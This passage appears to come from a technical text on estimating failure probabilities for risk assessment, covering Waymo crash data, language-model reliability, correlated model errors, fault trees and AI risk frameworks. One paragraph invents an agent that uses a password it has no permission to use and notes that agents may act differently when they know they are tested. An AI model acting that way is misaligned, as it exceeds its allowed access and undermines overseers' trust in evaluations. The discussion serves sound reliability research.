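Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, and it counts crashes regardless of fault. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the published rates and reductions, and the intervals are calculated from those counts using the same exact Poisson method as Waymo.

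| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23–0.37 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002–0.032 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Death | not given separately | – | – | – | – |

The rate of injury crashes is known to within about 16%. The rate for serious injuries is much less certain, with the upper end of its interval 14 times the lower end, but even the upper end is less than a sixth of the human benchmark.

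The human benchmark comes from police reports and excludes freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its own cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It doesn't make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those two comparisons probably understate the difference. The benchmark also doesn't account for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour, and this could shift the comparison either way.

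Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths. Its total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, so even with no fatal crashes the 95% upper bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the national rate they used. The bound would be 1.7 if one of the three most severe crashes was fatal, and 2.9 if all three were. There may have been more than three such crashes, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" when it can't obtain the police report in time.

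Indirect evidence suggests that the cars also cause deaths less often. Waymo points out that they don't speed, drink or look at a phone, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. But a learned system may cause deaths in other ways. In 2023, a driverless car from another company, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Counts of ordinary injury crashes give little warning of such events.

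### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked the comparison between driverless cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), using crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Operators of driverless cars had to report even trivial contacts, but human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the written accounts of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the incidents.

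Of these incidents, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas. The coding is subjective, but human drivers would have had about 200 over that distance, so the researchers would have had to misjudge well over a hundred for the difference to disappear. They found no reports of fatal crashes, but 50 million miles without one supports only an upper bound of about 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

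Results differ widely between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. An analyst assessing a service in San Francisco should start from the 35% reduction rather than the average across cities.

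Cruise cars were in 50 crashes serious enough to report, and Zoox cars in 10. Neither company published the mileage needed to turn these counts into rates. The 68% also depends on Waymo's own mileage figures.

### From the vehicle's rate to the component's

These studies measure the crash rate of the whole vehicle in traffic, which depends on its sensors, brakes and tracking software, on the remote staff who can give it information, and on how other people drive. Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions. The other driver probably caused many of these, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

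The cart example shows how hard it is to infer a component's pfd from injury data. Suppose a hundred yards use the cart for ten years and record six injuries among the 50,000 people who step into its path. The probability of injury is then 0.00012 per person, as in the opening example. To obtain the detector's pfd, the analyst divides this by the probability that a person fails to jump clear, then subtracts the brakes' failure probability, 0.0002. The pfd is 0.001 if one person in ten fails to jump clear, but 0.0004 if one in five does.

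An analyst would also need the number of demands to estimate a probability of failure on demand (pfd). Waymo's cars were in about seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, against a benchmark of 93. Converting the seven crashes into a pfd requires knowing how often pedestrians stepped into a car's path, which can't be determined from mileage.

The 271.3 million miles also combine many software and hardware releases. Waymo defends pooling them because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics and because researchers on earlier safety technologies also pooled products. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety, but a risk assessment of one release needs more caution. Between the end of 2024 and June 2026, the fleet drove about 12 million miles a month on average. At the overall rate, a release in service for one month would have about 8 injury crashes, compared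 with about 46 for human drivers, so the improvement would be clear. But a month without any serious injury would support an upper bound of only 0.24 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.21.

### A hierarchical model for language models

A language model's failure rate could be measured per task, conversation, response or hour of service. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use tasks, and define reliability as the probability that a model completes the next $n$ tasks without failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from the operational profile. If the model succeeds on a task with probability $\theta$, its reliability is $\theta^n$.

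Their method, HIP-LLM (for "hierarchical imprecise probability"), estimates $\theta$ for many kinds of task at once. It sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. It treats domains as unrelated, but assumes that success in one subdomain is informative about others in the same domain. The success probabilities in a domain therefore share a prior:

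$$\theta_j \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu\nu,\ (1-\mu)\nu\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the domain's average success probability, and $\nu$ expresses how closely the subdomains cluster around it. For given $\mu$ and $\nu$, a subdomain with $C_j$ successes in $N_j$ tests has the estimate

$$\hat\theta_j = \frac{C_j+\mu\nu}{N_j+\nu}$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.9 and $\nu$ is 50. A subdomain with 20 successes in 20 tests has an estimated success probability of 65/70, or 0.93, because the estimate also uses data from the rest of the domain. For a subdomain with 900 successes in 1,000 tests, the estimate stays at 0.90, and the subdomain's own data outweigh the prior.

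The assessor also has to estimate $\mu$ and $\nu$ from the tests, so these have their own priors, and the assessor may give ranges for the parameters of those priors. For example, the assessor may believe that the model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, with a confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for many combinations within the ranges and reports the lowest and highest results as an envelope. It then weights the subdomains and domains by their shares of use.

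The study applied the method to four models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models failed on 51% to 58% of the coding tasks and 9% to 45% of the reading tasks. With the study's weights, which favour reading, the published scores give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a success probability of about 0.81 per task, so it would complete ten tasks in a row about 12% of the time.

The results for GPT-4o are inconsistent. The score table lists 55.2% on one reading test, the figure quoted earlier to show dependence on the mix of questions. With that score, GPT-4o's overall success probability would be about 0.68, the lowest of the four models. But the plots rank it second, and the text gives every model a success probability of at least 0.80. Either the table or the plots must contain an error, so the 55.2% score needs checking before anyone relies on it.

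The envelopes do not correct a wrong profile. In a simulation with 1,900 tests, the true success probability was 0.586. With weights taken from the sizes of the data sets, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 0.571 to 0.575, and a plain beta estimate for each subdomain, with a uniform prior, gave 0.573. All these estimates were about 0.013 too low, and the hierarchy made little difference.

HIP-LLM also requires each task to start in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a chain of steps, because an early mistake can affect all the later steps.

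### Three models and a vote

Tunctürk and colleagues extend HIP-LLM to systems in which several agents cooperate. They estimate each agent's pfd for each class of demand, use a logical network to describe which agent failures make the whole system fail, and average the results over an uncertain operational profile. In their case study, three models read the same web page about a chemical, and a program keeps each hazard code that at least two of them report.

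The voting program can fail too. If it fails with probability $\theta_V$, and at least two of the three agents fail with probability $\Phi$, the system's failure probability in one class of demand is

$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\,\Phi$$

Adding agents can reduce $\Phi$ but never brings the total below $\theta_V$. Counting any two agent failures as a system failure usually overestimates the risk, because the vote still succeeds when two agents omit different codes.

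Each model read the pages of nine substances ten times. The last column gives the range of average pfds under the different priors, assuming that 80% of demands concern substances with several codes and that $\theta_V$ is 0.001.

| System | Failures, one code | Failures, several codes | Estimated pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005–0.036 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.082–0.126 |
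| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.339–0.377 |
| Vote, calculated from the agents | – | – | 0.036–0.062 |
| Vote, fitted to its own results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.012–0.050 |

The vote failed less often than either of the two weaker models but no less often than GPT-5-mini alone. Because GPT-5-mini hardly ever fails, the vote fails mainly when both of the other models do. If those two failed independently, this would happen on about 4% (0.10 × 0.43) of demands with several codes. Tunctürk and colleagues also varied $\theta_V$. If the voting program failed on 5% of demands, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini-2.5-Flash.

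The vote failed only once, when a server error removed Gemini-2.5-Flash's answer. The other two models then had to agree, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B omitted a code. The network didn't include this fallback, so it would have missed the failure even with a good estimate for each agent.

If the two weaker models had failed independently, both would have failed in about three runs, but no such run occurred. This is weak evidence that voting works better than calculated, because the failures depended on the substance. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed on only one of the seven substances with several codes, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed on three. If the substances each model fails on were unrelated, the two models would have none in common with probability 4/7. If they had shared one, the vote would have failed about seven times in 70.

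Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs on the same page don't count as ten separate demands. When they count each substance once, the estimated range for GPT-5-mini widens to 0.004–0.34 and the calculated range for the vote widens to 0.05–0.41, so the two largely overlap. Nine substances without a failure would show only that the failure probability is below 28%, at 95% confidence, even if they were a random sample of real demands, but Tunctürk and colleagues picked them by hand.

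### Rare and severe failures of agents

The failures measured in language models are frequent, with rates of a few per cent or more, and the studies don't grade them by severity. In the hazard-code study, a missing warning that a substance is toxic counts the same as a missing warning that it irritates the eyes. A risk assessment depends mainly on the severe failures. This is also true for vehicles, where Waymo's record establishes the rate of injuries but not of deaths.

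Testers can provoke severe failures by building a situation that invites them, but the resulting failure rate is per run in that situation, not per real task. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent in a simulated office finds a password it has no permission to use, and uses it in 12 of 100 runs. The 12% is the probability of this output given one branch of the input tree. If such a situation arises in one real task in 10,000, this branch contributes 0.000012 failures per task, and if it arises in one in a million, the contribution is 100 times smaller. Other situations that invite failure would add their own contributions. The test does not measure how often any of these situations arises, and the agent may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

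A direct measurement would sample the agent's real tasks. Supporting a claim of less than one severe failure per 100,000 tasks requires about 300,000 tasks with no severe failure. A person has to check what the agent did in each task, because an automatic judge's false flags could far outnumber the real failures.

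## Entering the estimate in the fault tree

A basic event in a fault tree needs a single probability, but a test campaign gives a range of plausible values for the pfd. The choice of value can change the computed risk by a factor of several. If a second component backs up the first, a wrong assumption about how likely the two are to fail together can change it much more.

### Mean, upper limit or whole distribution

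Suppose the illustrative detector has passed 2,995 demands without a failure. With a uniform prior, its pfd has a Beta(1, 2996) distribution. In the opening example, 50 people a year step into the cart's path, one in ten fails to jump clear, and the brakes fail with probability 0.0002. If the detector's pfd is $q$, the expected number of injuries a year is very nearly 50 × 0.1 × ($q$ + 0.0002).

| Value taken from the distribution | Detector's pfd | Injuries per year |
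|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.000017 | 0.0011 |
| Median | 0.00023 | 0.0022 |
| Mean | 0.00033 | 0.0027 |
| 95th percentile (upper limit) | 0.001 | 0.0060 |

The mean of the distribution is the right entry for calculating an expected number of injuries because, given what the analyst knows, it equals the probability that the detector misses the next person. If every basic event appears only once in the tree and the estimates are independent, the analyst can also calculate the mean probability of the top event from the mean probabilities of the basic events. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 compares mean values with its acceptance guidelines for changes in reactor risk.

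Multiplying the 95% limits of several failure probabilities does not generally give the 95% limit of their product. Suppose an accident requires three failures, and the 95% limit for each failure probability is three times its median. Multiplying the limits gives 27 times the product of the medians. If the estimates are independent and lognormal (their logarithms are normally distributed), the 95% limit for the product is only 6.7 times the product of the medians. In this example, an analyst who enters upper limits everywhere gets a figure about four times the correct 95% limit and can't say what confidence level it has.

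To carry the uncertainty through to the top event, the analyst enters a probability distribution for each basic event and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws one value from each distribution, calculates the probability of the top event, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution for the top event probability, from which the analyst can calculate the mean and percentiles.

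The draws must reflect what the estimates have in common. The cart's two hydraulic circuits each fail with probability 0.01, and they are presumably of the same make, with one maintenance record behind both figures. If the record is misleading, it is wrong for both, so the simulation should use the same draw $p$ for each circuit. The mean probability that both fail is then

$$E[p^2] = (E[p])^2 + \text{Var}(p)$$

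If the standard deviation is as large as the mean, as it is for the detector above, this gives 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, and the probability that the brakes fail rises from 0.0002 to 0.0003.

A single confidence statement about the pfd is harder to use than a full distribution. Suppose an assessor says only that the pfd is below 0.001 with probability 95%. In the worst case, the pfd is 0.001 if the assessor is right and 1 if not, so the probability of failure on the next demand is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.051. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues addressed this problem in their 2011 paper on conservative claims. To enter 0.001 in the fault tree with no further assumptions, an assessor must be more than 99.9% sure that the pfd is below some smaller value.

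### Two detectors in the same fog

Suppose the yard on the foggy coast adds a second, separately trained camera detector, and the cart brakes if either one reports a person. In any given condition, the two detectors have equal pfds. Each misses 0.00082 of all demands. The probability that both miss the same demand is higher than the square of that figure, 0.00000067, even if the two fail independently within each condition.

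| Condition | Share of demands | pfd of each detector | Both miss, in this condition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.000000007 |
| Night | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00000025 |
| Fog | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 |
| **All demands** | **1.00** | | | **0.0000053** |

The probability that both detectors fail is about eight times the product of their average failure probabilities. When one misses, there is probably fog, and in fog the other is more likely to miss too.

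Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this effect for conventional software in 1985. They defined the difficulty $\theta(x)$ of a demand $x$ as the probability that a program fails on it, when the program is a random pick from all those that a development process might produce. Two separately developed programs both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over the demands,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

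This is the same formula as for the hydraulic circuits, except that the variance now measures how much demands differ in difficulty. The variance is zero only if all demands are equally hard. In the yard it is 0.0000046, nearly seven times the independent term.

The figure of 0.0000053 is itself too low if difficulty varies within a condition. In the example where the pfd is 0.04 in dense fog, which makes up a fifth of the foggy demands, and 0.0025 in light haze, the probability that both detectors miss rises to 0.0000165. For two detectors with the same difficulties, dividing the demands more finely can raise the result but never lower it.

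Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs from two different processes, with difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance can be negative if the demands that are hard for one program are easy for the other. Suppose the second detector uses a thermal camera, with a pfd of 0.001 in daylight, when warm ground can hide a person, 0.0001 at night and 0.0005 in fog. Its average pfd is 0.00075, only slightly lower than that of the ordinary camera. But the two detectors fail together on only 0.00000035 of demands, which is about a fifteenth of the figure for two ordinary cameras and less than if their failures were independent.

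Testing both detectors on the same demands would measure their joint failure probability directly, but a 95% bound of 0.0000053 would take about 570,000 demands without a joint failure. The analyst can instead split the event tree by weather and treat the detectors as independent within each branch, if the branches are fine enough. The analyst can also use a beta factor, the share of one component's failures in which the other fails at the same time. It is 0.6% for two camera detectors with the three weather classes, and 2% once the analyst separates haze from dense fog.

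Two copies of one network that receive the same picture fail together, so their beta factor is 100%. The analyst should give both copies the same basic event so that the fault-tree program doesn't square its probability. The two computers that run the copies can still fail separately, so each keeps its own event.

### Shared failures in programs and networks

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in a 1986 experiment. Students at two American universities, working without cooperating, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence decision. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently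 at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

Separately trained language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more answer options, the rate was 42% against 13%. Agreement was somewhat higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. Buying from two suppliers therefore gives less diversity than it seems to, and that diversity may shrink further as models become more accurate.

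These rates matter mainly for voting. If three models give three different wrong answers, there is no majority, and a program can treat that as an alarm, but it will accept a wrong answer that all three share. An AND gate in a fault tree needs the probability that all the models are wrong, whether or not their answers match. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to measuring this. All 37 models it tested answered the same 160 questions incorrectly, out of more than 12,000. If each model had failed independently on 80% of the questions, all 37 would have failed together on only about three. Some of the 160 may have wrong answer keys, which would count correct answers as failures.

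*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a specialised field. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors, though weak models can also outvote a strong one. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions.

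All three studies use examination questions, on which models fail often. They don't show how strongly the failures of two detectors with pfds near 0.001 would depend on each other, so an analyst can't take a beta factor from them. But they make it hard to justify entering the product of the two pfds without testing both networks on the same demands.

### One complex channel and one simple one

Littlewood and John Rushby (2011) proposed a way round the problem for some systems with two channels. Channel A is complex and does the normal work. Channel B is very simple and can only bring the system to a safe state. The assessor estimates an ordinary pfd, $p_A$, for channel A. For channel B, the assessor estimates the probability $p_B$ that it is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure.

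Whether B is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. Fog may make A more likely to fail, but it can't introduce a fault into a program built without any. Given $p_A$, the probability that A fails on a demand, and $p_B$, the probability that B is imperfect, the two events are therefore independent. If the assessor conservatively assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, the probability that both fail is at most $p_A \times p_B$.

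The assessor doesn't know $p_A$ and $p_B$, and doubts about the two may be linked. A misunderstood requirement, for example, could put faults in both channels. As *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains, the proposal sets aside a probability $C$ that some such common cause makes both channels fail for certain. With $P_A$ and $P_B$ as the assessor's mean values otherwise, the system's failure probability is

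$$C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B$$

The chapter's example uses 0.001 for both means and 0.00001 for $C$, which it gives as the lowest common-cause figure that British nuclear practice allows. The result is 0.000011. The judged value of $C$ accounts for ten elevenths of this, so making channel A ten times more reliable would hardly change the total.

A learned component is a natural choice for channel A, since nobody would claim that it is perfect. For the illustrative cart, channel B could be a laser scanner with a short program that brakes whenever anything reflects the beam within stopping distance. The program is so small that engineers can check every case. Suppose they estimate the probability that the program has a fault at 0.01 and $C$ at 0.00001. With the detector's pfd of 0.00082, the probability that both channels fail is 0.000018, about 45 times lower than for the detector alone.

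But a perfect program is one that fulfils its specification, and the specification doesn't cover what the laser can't see. If the scanner can't see in dense fog, the cart then depends on the detector alone. Dense fog makes up 1% of demands and the detector misses 4% of those, which adds 0.0004 to the failure probability. The total is then 0.00041, so the second channel has only halved the risk. Engineers can restore most of the benefit with another simple rule that stops the cart whenever the scanner can't detect a fixed reflector, although the cart loses working time as a result.

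The fault tree also needs hardware events for the scanner, because a burnt-out laser can disable it even if its program has no faults. The scanner will also trigger braking for pallets and blowing plastic, which raises the rate of unnecessary stops.

The argument works best where a simple rule can recognise or prevent the harm without understanding the task. For a language model that makes payments, a program can refuse any transfer above a limit or to an unlisted account. No short program can tell whether a model's tax advice is wrong. A second language model might be able to, but it is not simple or plausibly free of faults, and it may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrate less accurate models because they mark shared errors as correct. Such a monitor therefore needs a measured probability that both models fail together, rather than an estimate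 of the probability that the monitor is free of faults.

### Entries without test evidence

The simplest substitute for a measured pfd is 1. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's association, proposed this in 2021 in its guidance for software common-cause failure. The analyst assumes that the whole digital system fails, computes the rise in core damage frequency, and uses the NRC's risk regions to decide how much protection the software needs. Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2021) object in *Quantitative Risk Analysis of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* that this can hide the safety gained by replacing old analog equipment. The assumption is still useful as a first calculation, because if the total is acceptable with a 1 in the tree, the PRA does not require testing the software.

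For the cart with no scanner, a detector pfd of 1 gives five injuries a year, which is unacceptable. Adding a scanner that fails on one demand in 1,000 in every condition brings the figure back to 0.006 a year, the same as for a detector with a pfd of 0.001 and no scanner. A designer could then rely on the scanner for safety and treat the detector as a convenience that gives early, gentle braking.

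A less drastic option is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the unknown pfd and recalculates the frequency of the top event. For the cart without a scanner, a pfd of 0.0001 gives 0.0015 injuries a year, 0.001 gives 0.006, and 0.01 gives 0.051. If the owner accepts at most 0.01 injuries a year, the detector's pfd has to be below 0.0018. About 1,660 failure-free tests would support that at 95% confidence, so the analyst can use the result to plan testing. Sensitivity analysis can also show that an unknown input hardly matters, when the result stays acceptable over the input's whole plausible range.

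Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the tests on the reactor control software, has developed ways to estimate software failure probabilities from little data. Its engineers first build a fault tree of the hardware, then add the ways in which software could issue an unsafe command or pass on wrong information. They treat software that appears in several redundant divisions as a possible source of common-cause failure. A method called BAHAMAS then estimates the failure probabilities by combining a classification of software defects with human reliability analysis, which assigns error rates to tasks such as writing and reviewing code. A modified beta-factor model uses scores for defences such as diversity to estimate how much of the failure probability comes from failures shared between divisions.

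Bao and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a highly redundant digital trip system. Their later report, *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), cautions that its results rest on very limited design and test data and do not evaluate any actual system. The numbers are therefore best treated as structured judgement. The method also transfers poorly to a trained network, because error rates for writing and reviewing code are some evidence about the program around the network but little evidence about gaps in its training images. The 2022 report treats AI-aided control as a future application.

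### Expert judgement and PRA for advanced AI

There are no service records for the catastrophic harms that general-purpose AI systems might cause, and no profile to sample from. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that ordinary PRA also fails because a neural network has no subcomponents with their own failure rates, and because an AI system may find new ways to fail. New ways to fail are hardly a concern for a detector with fixed parameters, but they are a serious one for an agent that chooses its own steps.

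Their framework keeps the causal chains of PRA and replaces the probabilities with bands. Assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge, means of access and areas of impact, and build scenarios in which these lead to harm. They break each scenario into steps, such as whether a capability exists, whether somebody misuses it, and whether harm follows. They then choose one of nine likelihood levels, ranging from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion, and one of six severity levels. Test results serve as evidence for a step. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that figure partly supports the estimate for the step "circumvention of safety guidelines".

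Bands avoid false precision but lose information when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. If assessors can place each of three probabilities only within a factor of ten, the product may lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. PRA also adds up the frequencies of its scenarios, whereas the framework's report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios, so that milder ones don't dilute the worst. Twenty independent scenarios of equal severity, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, would get the same level as a single one, although the chance that at least one occurs is about 1 in 50.

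Teams make independent estimates and then compare their reasoning, and the highest well-justified value is used to guard against underestimation. This has the same drawback as entering upper limits throughout a fault tree. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the results are subjective, hard to validate and not perfectly reproducible. They make the modest but reasonable claim that documented orders of magnitude are a better basis for decisions than unexamined intuition.

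Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, call the framework's choice of scenarios "systematic, but potentially overwhelming" and select fewer, mainly cyberattacks. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success probability of each step and the damage. For each quantity, experts give a most likely value and a range, first without AI and then with a model that has a given benchmark score. As in an ordinary PRA, Monte Carlo simulation combines these distributions, giving a distribution of yearly damage instead of a band.

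The arithmetic is sounder, but the inputs are still judgements. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models assume independent parameters without good reason. A model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at evading detection. Ten parameters have 45 possible pairwise correlations, and experts can hardly estimate them all. Nobody can check the predictions against outcomes either, because the catastrophes haven't happened. The paper also considers using language models as simulated experts, and warns of circularity when the estimator resembles the system being assessed.

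The probability that at least one of several events occurs can depend heavily on whether the events are independent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm within five years to 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if current practice continues. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. The survey's headline figures don't show where the combined probability lies between these two.

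All such totals omit scenarios that nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current models give something like lower bounds, which can help to rank protective measures but can't show that a risk is below a limit. *Dark Speculation* (2025) regards this as the main obstacle and proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes while insurance underwriters independently assign probabilities to them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to combine test results, usage data and incident reports in one model as an unsolved question.

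### What regulators accept

In functional-safety practice, IEC 61508 attaches no probability to systematic failures, so software adds nothing to the calculated failure probability of a safety function. This amounts to entering 0 for software failure in the fault tree. The Nuclear Energy Institute's bounding calculation, which the nuclear industry has proposed for American reactors, enters 1. A pfd estimated by testing lies between the two, but neither approach requires one.

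IEC 61508 offers a route through operating experience, called "proven in use". About 460,000 failure-free hours would show, at 99% confidence, a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, the weakest requirement the standard sets for continuous operation. The conditions are much the same as those for test results, and according to the chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's approach, they are so strict that the route is "all but inapplicable" to most software. For learned components, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to it, can apply them with additional methods, or cannot apply them.

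The NRC requires applicants to show that they have found and dealt with the ways in which a common-cause software failure could disable a reactor's protection. Its 2018 principles allowed either a deterministic or a best-estimate analysis. In 2023 its commissioners also approved risk-informed approaches, so applicants may be able to use a software failure probability in their argument. The approval did not settle how to estimate that probability. According to Bao and colleagues, nuclear PRA still had no generally accepted way to model digital systems in 2021. An applicant who agrees with the regulators' joint paper of 2024 that no method exists for estimating an AI component's failure probability can still enter a probability of 1 in the fault tree.

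Rules for the most capable AI systems call for estimates but don't specify how to make them. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers to model and estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods. California's SB 53 describes a catastrophic risk by its consequences, more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, and has developers set and assess their own thresholds.

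## Keeping the estimate valid after changes

An estimate may stay in a fault tree for years, but the tests behind it covered one version of the component under one operational profile. Zhao recommends that the assessment record state the version, the profile, the rules for judging outputs, a review date, and the changes that call for an earlier reassessment. How much of the evidence remains usable depends on what changed. If only the judge changes, for example, testers can keep all the outputs and grade them again.

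### A bound for a new profile

If a component's use changes after it has passed all its tests, those tests still support a claim about its pfd, though usually a weaker one. Bishop and Povyakalo show how to calculate the new bound. Let $n_i$ be the number of failure-free tests in class $i$, $q_i$ the unknown pfd in that class and $p_i$ the class's share of demands in the new profile. The probability that the component passes every test is $\prod_i(1-q_i)^{n_i}$. The 95% confidence bound is the highest overall pfd, $\sum_i p_i q_i$, among all combinations of $q_i$ for which this probability is at least 0.05.

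In the worst case, all the failures lie in the class that has the largest new share for its number of tests. If that class had at least three tests, a slightly pessimistic bound is

$$\text{pfd} \le \ln 20 \cdot \max_i \frac{p_i}{n_i}$$

If the shares haven't changed, this is the usual $3/n$. Suppose the example detector has passed 2,996 tests in the foggy yard's proportions: 2,097 in daylight, 749 at night and 150 in fog.

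| Use after the tests | Daylight | Night | Fog | Snow (never tested) | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Foggier year | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Scenario that occurs only in fog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Some snow | 0.686 | 0.245 | 0.049 | 0.02 | 0.021 |

In the last row, the analyst has to assume that the detector always fails in snow, because no test contradicts this. Zhao likewise warns that reweighting can't replace observations from untested conditions.

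Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 tests in five classes, with only six in the rarest. If a tenth of all demands moves to that class, its share rises from 0.002 to 0.102 and the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.040 (0.051 by the simple formula). With 300 more tests in that class beforehand, the worst case would be a shift towards another thinly tested class, with a bound of 0.0023. With 300 extra tests in each of the five classes, the bound stays at 0.001 as long as no class gains more than a tenth of all demands.

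The calculation assumes that the pfd within each class stays the same. If dense fog replaces light haze, the share of the fog class may not change, but the bound no longer holds.

### Moving tests with the profile

Haensel and colleagues make the adjustment a routine in which the manufacturer recalculates the estimated risk whenever the fleet's pooled counts change the profile. The manufacturer takes the pfd of class $i$ to be $1/(2+t_i)$ after $t_i$ successes in that class. If the estimated risk exceeds a fixed limit, the manufacturer runs more tests in the classes whose share has grown.

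For the cart, the estimate is 0.0010 under the original profile and 0.0016 in the foggier year. About 250 more failure-free tests in fog would lower the second estimate to 0.0010.

Haensel and colleagues simulated a move between two cities with different street patterns, using 200 classes and 1.8 million initial tests. They needed few extra tests until the profile began to shift. A fixed allowance of 200 tests per cycle kept the risk below the limit at first but was not enough by the end, so they recommend adding more tests whenever the limit requires it. The simulation mainly checks the calculation, because the estimate depends only on the classes' shares of the profile and the numbers of tests.

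The updated profile also lags behind the real one, because each update adds the new counts to all the old ones. If 5% of the first 10,000 logged demands occur in fog and 25% of the next 1,000 do, the updated fog share is only 6.8%. Haensel and colleagues leave weighting data by age to later work.

### Why an alarm for unusual inputs gives no new pfd

Monitoring for a shift means comparing recent demands with the profile. If the profile still holds, about ten of 200 demands in the foggy yard should occur in fog. The chance of 20 or more is only about 0.3%, so a count that high would suggest that the profile has changed. But one yard takes four years to produce 200 demands. A visibility gauge would reveal a foggier climate much sooner, although the share of hours with fog may differ from the share of demands in fog.

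Engineers can also add a program that flags pictures unlike the training data, which can react to conditions that nobody has named. Suppose it flagged 30 of the 2,996 test demands, or 1%, and now flags 5%. The analyst then knows that the weight of the flagged class has changed, but not the detector's pfd in that class. The 30 failure-free tests show only that this pfd was below about 0.1. The bound for the new profile is therefore 0.005, five times the old one.

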